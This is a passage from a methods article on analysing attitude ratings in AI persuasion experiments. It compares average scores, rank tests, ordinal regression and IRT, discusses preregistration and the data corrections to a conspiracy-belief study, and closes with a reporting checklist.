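Fu and Green ran related checks on a door-to-door canvassing experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, with 1,578 respondents. Five questions measured attitudes to undocumented immigrants and three measured views on immigration policy. After adjustment for earlier answers, the full conversation raised the attitude index by 0.42 points and the policy index by 0.69. The policy index generally moved about 1.55 points for each point on the attitude index, so the policy effect corresponds to about 0.44 points on the attitude index (0.69/1.55). This is close to the measured 0.42, so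 one underlying shift explains both effects well.

They also tested whether the two indices worked the same way in all three experimental groups. They found no clear evidence of a difference (*p* = 0.17), but this doesn't rule one out. The canvassing study had an advantage over most AI experiments because its surveys didn't reveal any connection to the canvassers' visits, so respondents had little help in guessing the desired answer.

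### When IRT is not worth the trouble

No AI persuasion experiment seems to use IRT for its main outcome, although the literature is large and there may be one. The basic income study and the British experiments used plain averages, which was sensible because their goal was to estimate average effects.

With only one question, IRT adds nothing to ordinal regression, because there are no other answers to show how well the question works. IRT is also a problem in small samples. Five questions with five options each have 25 parameters, and if 2% of 100 people choose "strongly disagree" on a question, two people determine where the threshold for that option lies. Averaging the answers is safer in a small study. In simulations by Fu and Green, an index of three to five questions with five options each rose almost in a straight line with the latent attitude.

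Three questions are also barely enough to test whether they measure one attitude, because a linear model with one attitude can usually reproduce their three correlations exactly. A fourth question makes a real test possible. Random assignment helps too, because the effects across the questions should follow a particular pattern if they all measure a single attitude.

Finally, some outcomes don't belong on one scale. Fu and Green give the example of cash payments to poor families, which researchers may judge by school enrolment, vaccination and nutrition. A programme can easily improve one of these without the others, even though all three could be called signs of child well-being. Similarly, an AI could change people's opinion of a policy without changing their trust in its supporters or their intention to vote. Researchers should estimate such effects separately and correct for the number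 of tests.

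## Choosing an analysis and reporting it

Average scores, rank tests, ordinal regression and IRT answer different questions, so no single method suits every persuasion study.

| Method | Question it answers | Main assumptions | Data it needs | Typical failure | Sign of that failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average scores | How far did the AI move the average score? | The scores reflect the distances that matter | One or more questions with any number of options | Gains and losses cancel out, or a ceiling hides gains | Shares cross between groups, or many answers sit at one end |
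| Rank tests | Does a random person from the AI group tend to answer higher than a random control? | Common answers deserve more weight than rare ones | One answer or score per person | Finds nothing when the AI spreads opinions out | A result near 50% although the shares differ clearly |
| Ordinal regression | How far did the latent attitude move, and how did the share of each answer change? | A bell-shaped latent attitude, shared thresholds and usually equal spreads | One question with a reasonable number of answers for each option | One coefficient misstates the change at some cutoffs | Predicted shares differ from observed ones |
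| IRT | How far did the attitude behind several questions move? | The questions measure one attitude and work the same way in both groups | At least three questions, preferably more, and hundreds of people | Mistakes a change on one question for a change in the whole attitude | Effects differ widely between questions |

Researchers can fit average scores, ordinal regression and IRT with Bayesian methods, but this doesn't remove any of the assumptions in the table.

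### How a rank test scores the answers

Rank tests give more weight to common answers because they replace each answer with its position in the ranking. The usual test for two groups, the Mann–Whitney test, orders everyone from lowest answer to highest and gives tied people the average of their positions. In the invented experiment with 1,000 people per group, 390 people answered 1. They share positions 1 to 390, so each gets 195.5. Those who answered 2, 3, 4 and 5 get 600.5, 1,010.5, 1,440.5 and 1,835.5.

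The gap between two neighbouring options always equals the average of the numbers of people who chose each one. Here the gaps range from 395 to 430, so the test is almost the same as comparing average scores on the 1 to 5 scale. In the reversal example, where the AI raised the latent mean but lowered the average score, most people chose 4 or 5, so with 1,000 people per group the gap between 4 and 5 is about 12 times the gap between 1 and 2.

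The same answers can therefore support different conclusions:

| Analysis | Experiment with 1,000 people per group | Reversal example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average scores | +0.22 points (*p* = 0.0003) | −0.17 points (*p* < 0.001) |
| Rank test, chance of scoring higher | 54.6% (*p* = 0.0003) | 48.9% (*p* ≈ 0.35) |
| Ordinal logit with equal spreads, odds ratio | 1.33 (*p* = 0.0003) | about 0.9 (*p* ≈ 0.35) |
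| Ordinal probit with unequal spreads, latent shift | about +0.16 SD | +0.20 SD |

The choice of analysis hardly matters in the first experiment. In the reversal example, a researcher could report, without making a calculation error, that the AI lowered support, had no detectable effect or raised support.

Standard rank tests also can't adjust for the first answer, which can greatly reduce precision. An ordinal regression with the first answer as a covariate is usually a better choice.

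### Comparing methods in simulations

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, compared two multilevel models for studies in which people rate computer-written texts. One was a linear mixed model, which treats the ratings as evenly spaced, and the other was an ordered probit model. The researchers took realistic thresholds and amounts of variation from earlier datasets, then simulated 100 experiments for each combination of settings:

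- 3 or 10 ratings per text;
- 50, 100 or 500 items per system;
- a true difference between two systems of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the average distance between neighbouring thresholds;
- low, average or high variation between raters and between items.

The ordinal model had more power in every setting, meaning it detected the true difference more often. With 50 items, it did about as well as the linear model with 100. Its advantage was largest when variation was high and the difference was small, and it nearly disappeared in extra simulations with extremely low variation.

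Howcroft and Rieser's simulations don't establish their conclusion that ordinal models will always give more reliable results. The simulated ratings came from an ordered probit model, which favours that model. The simulations also never included two equally good systems, so the false-positive rates are unknown, and a test can appear powerful just because its false-positive rate is too high.

That is a real possibility here. Each simulated rater judged 25 texts, so the smallest design had about 12 raters. For the linear model, the researchers used software that corrects *p*-values for small samples. The standard test in the ordinal software has no such correction, and with about 12 raters an uncorrected test can give a false positive nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. Part of the ordinal model's advantage may come from this difference. The choice of model should also affect power much less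 in a persuasion experiment with one answer from each of several thousand people.

*Model-Assisted Bayesian Estimators of Transparent Population Level Summary Measures for Ordinal Outcomes* (2025) simulated 2,000 medical trials per setting, and false-positive rates stayed around 5% for every measure. When the treatment multiplied the odds equally at every cutoff, a proportional odds model had about the same power as *net benefit*, the chance that a treated person does better than a control minus the chance of doing worse. Reducing the outcome to yes or no tended to give enough power only when the cutoff fell where the treatment effect was largest. Researchers can't know that place in advance, and choosing it after seeing the results would produce false positives.

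### Comparing methods on real answers

At least two AI persuasion experiments have published results from more than one kind of regression. Salvi and colleagues reached the same main conclusion with ordinal and linear regression. In *The AI's Poker Face*, 616 people gave their opinion on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). In the linear regression, an AI arguing "not far enough" moved people who started at the midpoint an estimated 0.96 points toward its position, and one arguing "too far" moved them an estimated 0.38 points toward its own. Ordered beta regression gave the same main results, but one interaction was no longer significant.

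The two models are most likely to disagree about interactions. In the linear regression, the effect of the AI arguing "not far enough" grew by 0.25 points for each point closer to "too far" that someone started. Part of that pattern may be a floor effect near 0, which ordered beta regression partly accounts for.

*Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers, reports both linear and ordinal results for ratings from 1 to 7. The researchers expected the two sets of results to be similar because the answers were not very skewed and fewer than 21% of answers in any condition were at the top or bottom of the scale. Such figures are worth reporting in any study, although 21% is not an established safe limit.

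Researchers can also check whether a result holds under many scorings. *BeliefScope* (2026), which examines how language models respond to evidence and to pressure, used 5,000 sets of increasing scores for questions with five answer options and 99 for questions with three. The difference of interest stayed positive under every scoring, and a cumulative logit model gave a difference in the same direction. The answers came from language models, but the same test would work on human ratings.

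The main effects kept their direction in these comparisons. The conclusions that changed in other comparisons were more fragile, such as the ranking of two films and workload differences with *p*-values just below 0.05. That pattern fits the mathematics, but few published comparisons exist, and researchers may be more willing to publish a second analysis when it agrees with the first.

### A procedure for choosing

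1. Fix the effect and the unit. Write down whose attitudes count, when to measure them, what the control group does, and whether the result will be in scale points, shares or SDs.
2. Inspect the answers by group. Plot how many people gave each answer before and after the conversation, and look for pile-ups at the ends and the midpoint.
3. Check whether the shares cross, with the AI group higher at some cutoffs and lower at others.
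4. Choose the main model. Averages adjusted for the baseline suit most questions about an average effect. Ordinal regression suits a single question with few options when the change in each answer matters, and IRT suits a claim about an attitude behind several questions.
5. Name one alternative that relaxes the main model's most doubtful assumption.
6. Report the shares in each group as well as the model's estimate.

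Researchers who see the results before choosing a statistical model can pick whichever one gives the answer they want. They can avoid this by working through steps 2 to 5 on pilot data and then preregistering their choices, which means publishing a dated plan before the main study. They should repeat the checks on the final data, but report the planned analysis whatever the checks show.

The analysis plan should specify how the outcome is scored. In the first experiment of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, the preregistered outcome was the average of the answers to five questions, with answers flipped when the AI argued for less belief. One question, about a donation, was scored as either 0 or 100. Deciding to donate therefore moves a person's average by 20 points, as much as a 25-point change in each of the other four answers. Preregistering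 this weighting shows readers that the researchers chose it before seeing the results, though it doesn't make the weighting right.

The plan should also include a fallback analysis in case an assumption fails. Dalmiere and colleagues planned an analysis of covariance, which assumes that the first answer is related to the outcome in the same way in every group. The assumption failed, so they added a regression without that assumption and labelled it as chosen after the experiment. In that regression, the advantage of a model trained to persuade over one trained only on conspiracy material was 0.146 among people with low starting scores and 0.019 among those with high ones. These results would have been more convincing if the plan had included the second regression.

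A useful alternative analysis tests the assumption in doubt. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* lists four checks: treating the AI model as a fixed effect, adding demographic variables, using logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes, and leaving out one issue at a time. All are sensible, but none tests whether the results depend on the spacing of the attitude ratings. Aldahoul and colleagues did not use ratings, so they varied the comparison instead. Their main conclusions held when they left out chats in which the participant wrote nothing, and when they used only the untreated group or only the neutral AI as the baseline.

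### Applying it to one question

The debates between people and GPT-4 had a single outcome question with five options. The effect of interest might be the difference between debating GPT-4 when it has personal information and debating a human who doesn't. That difference might be expressed in shares or scale points rather than as an odds ratio.

Salvi and colleagues probably reduced ceiling effects through their choice of topics. They started with 60 topics, had 60 people rate them, and removed the 10 with the most unanimous opinions, then another 20 that seemed least debatable. Analysts still need to inspect the answers by group, since people can hold extreme opinions on opposite sides of a divisive topic.

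A check for crossing shares would be weak because most conditions had only 150 people. When about half of each group is above a cutoff, the difference between the two shares has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points before adjusting for the first answer. A crossing of a few points could easily be chance, and the check could easily miss a real crossing of that size.

Ordinal regression is a good main model here, and linear regression is a reasonable alternative. A table of observed and predicted shares for all five answers would complete the report. The later correction to the personalisation estimate was due to a calculation error, which fitting a second model would not reliably reveal.

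### Applying it to four questions

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* used 720 messages written by 24 language models and measured opinions on ten policies, with four questions per policy. The researchers preregistered a meta-analysis relating a model's average effect to its size.

Averaging the four answers is a sensible main analysis because the study concerns average effects. Researchers would first plot each question by group and check for crossings on each policy. The best alternative is to repeat the analysis for each question. If larger models had an advantage on only one question, the conclusion should be about that question. Item response theory (IRT) would be worthwhile if answers to the four questions shifted by very different amounts. The final report could also include the share of each group above the midpoint.

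The title's claim about diminishing returns needs an extra check because it compares effect sizes, and a compressed scale could make additional persuasion look smaller than it is. Suppose again that a slider position is the percentage of a normal curve below a person's latent attitude. If one message moves someone from 60 to 64, a message with twice the latent effect moves them to 67.8, compared with 68 if the scale were not compressed. If the first message instead moves someone from 85 to 89, the message with twice the latent effect adds 7.2 points rather than 8. Compression is therefore unlikely to explain much of the diminishing returns unless most people started near the end of the scale.

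### The notice in *Science*

A sound statistical model is of little use if the dataset is wrong. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the reduction lasted two months. The paper won a major prize from the publisher of *Science* in February 2026. In June, the journal issued an expression of concern, which warns readers about a possible problem while an investigation continues.

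Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* summarised two problems that the researchers had reported to the journal. The analysis code applied the screening criteria differently from how the manuscript described them, and an error in merging code had added spliced rows to the public dataset. The researchers said that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

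On 29 September 2026, Costello and colleagues added the corrected data to their public archive. The screened sample is now 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, or 2,094 in total. Of these, 2,044 had complete answers from before and after the conversation. The original abstract gave 2,190 participants. The estimated reduction in belief is still about 20%. As of early December, *Science* does not appear to have published a ruling or a formal correction, so the corrected figures come only from the researchers.

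The main finding probably survives the corrected screening, which leaves 96 fewer people, about 4% of the original number. Even if the AI had no effect on those 96, including them would only have reduced an effect of 16 points to 15.3. Because 96 is a net difference, more people than that could have entered and left the sample, but the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Results for small subgroups could be more sensitive to the corrections than the overall average.

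The archive now shows how many people left the sample at each stage, which attempt the researchers kept when someone made several, and how they coded every variable. A separate archive contains the code and the files needed to reconstruct the dataset. Without such records, outsiders can't tell whether the researchers applied an exclusion rule as they described it. Outsiders also need the raw ratings to interpret "20%", since falls from 80 to 64 and from 50 to 40 are both 20% reductions.

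Nyhan argued that journals should reproduce results from the researchers' data and code before publication. Other researchers often can't do this afterwards. When Kaiser and Lepinteur looked for economics papers that used rating scales for outcomes other than wellbeing, they had to drop 17 of 33 otherwise suitable papers because the replication files were missing or the data were protected.

### How exclusions change a simple count

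Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined a different dataset from the one in *Science*, collected from people who visited a public website to try the conspiracy study's chatbot. It has no control group, so it can't show how much the AI changed anyone's mind, but the analysis does show how much the results depend on the rules for processing answers.

After the conversation, 61% of visitors were less certain of their theory, 23% were unchanged and 17% were more certain. About 6% answered 0 both times, and Dollman suggests one would probably want to exclude them because they never believed the theory. This would raise the share who became less certain to 65%. Another 3% answered 50 both times, but the slider started at 50, so some of them may never have touched it. Excluding them too would raise the share to 67%.

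A larger choice is what to count as a conspiracy theory. An AI judged that 44% of visitors who wrote a long enough description had not described one, but two-thirds of that 44% continued anyway. If everyone else continued too, about a third of the people who entered the conversation had no conspiracy theory to debunk, according to the AI.

Dollman also divided the slider into seven categories, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". As with other stance labels, a small move can change a person's category when a larger one doesn't. For example, a fall from 66 to 64 crosses a category boundary, but a fall from 84 to 66 does not.

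### What a sound report contains

Poor reporting and analysis of ratings are common outside AI persuasion too. Schrum and colleagues judged that only 3 of 110 papers on human-robot interaction designed and tested their rating scales properly. Their standard is strict, since they count analysing a single question as a mistake, but they also found that many papers did not check the assumptions of their tests or correct for multiple comparisons.

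Readers should look for the following in a report on AI persuasion:

| What the report should contain | What to conclude if it is missing |
|---|---|
| A randomised control group, with a description of what its members did | Serious: the change may not come from the AI's arguments |
| The number of people at each stage, with exclusions by group and the reason for each | Serious: the effect may depend on who was left out |
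| The exact questions, answer options and scores, including any flipping | Serious: the size of the effect has no clear meaning |
| The share of people giving each answer, by group | Distrust claims about subgroups, polarisation or small differences between AI models |
| An effect in the original units, with an interval | Find the starting share or the SD before judging an odds ratio or a standardised effect |
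| A dated plan for the outcome, scoring, exclusions, sample size and main model | Give little weight to results that are only just significant |
| One alternative analysis that tests a doubtful assumption | Trust the direction of a large average effect more than interactions or rankings |
| The effect on each question, if there are several | Don't assume that the whole attitude moved |
| De-identified answers and working code | Errors in screening or merging may remain hidden, even if everything else looks sound |
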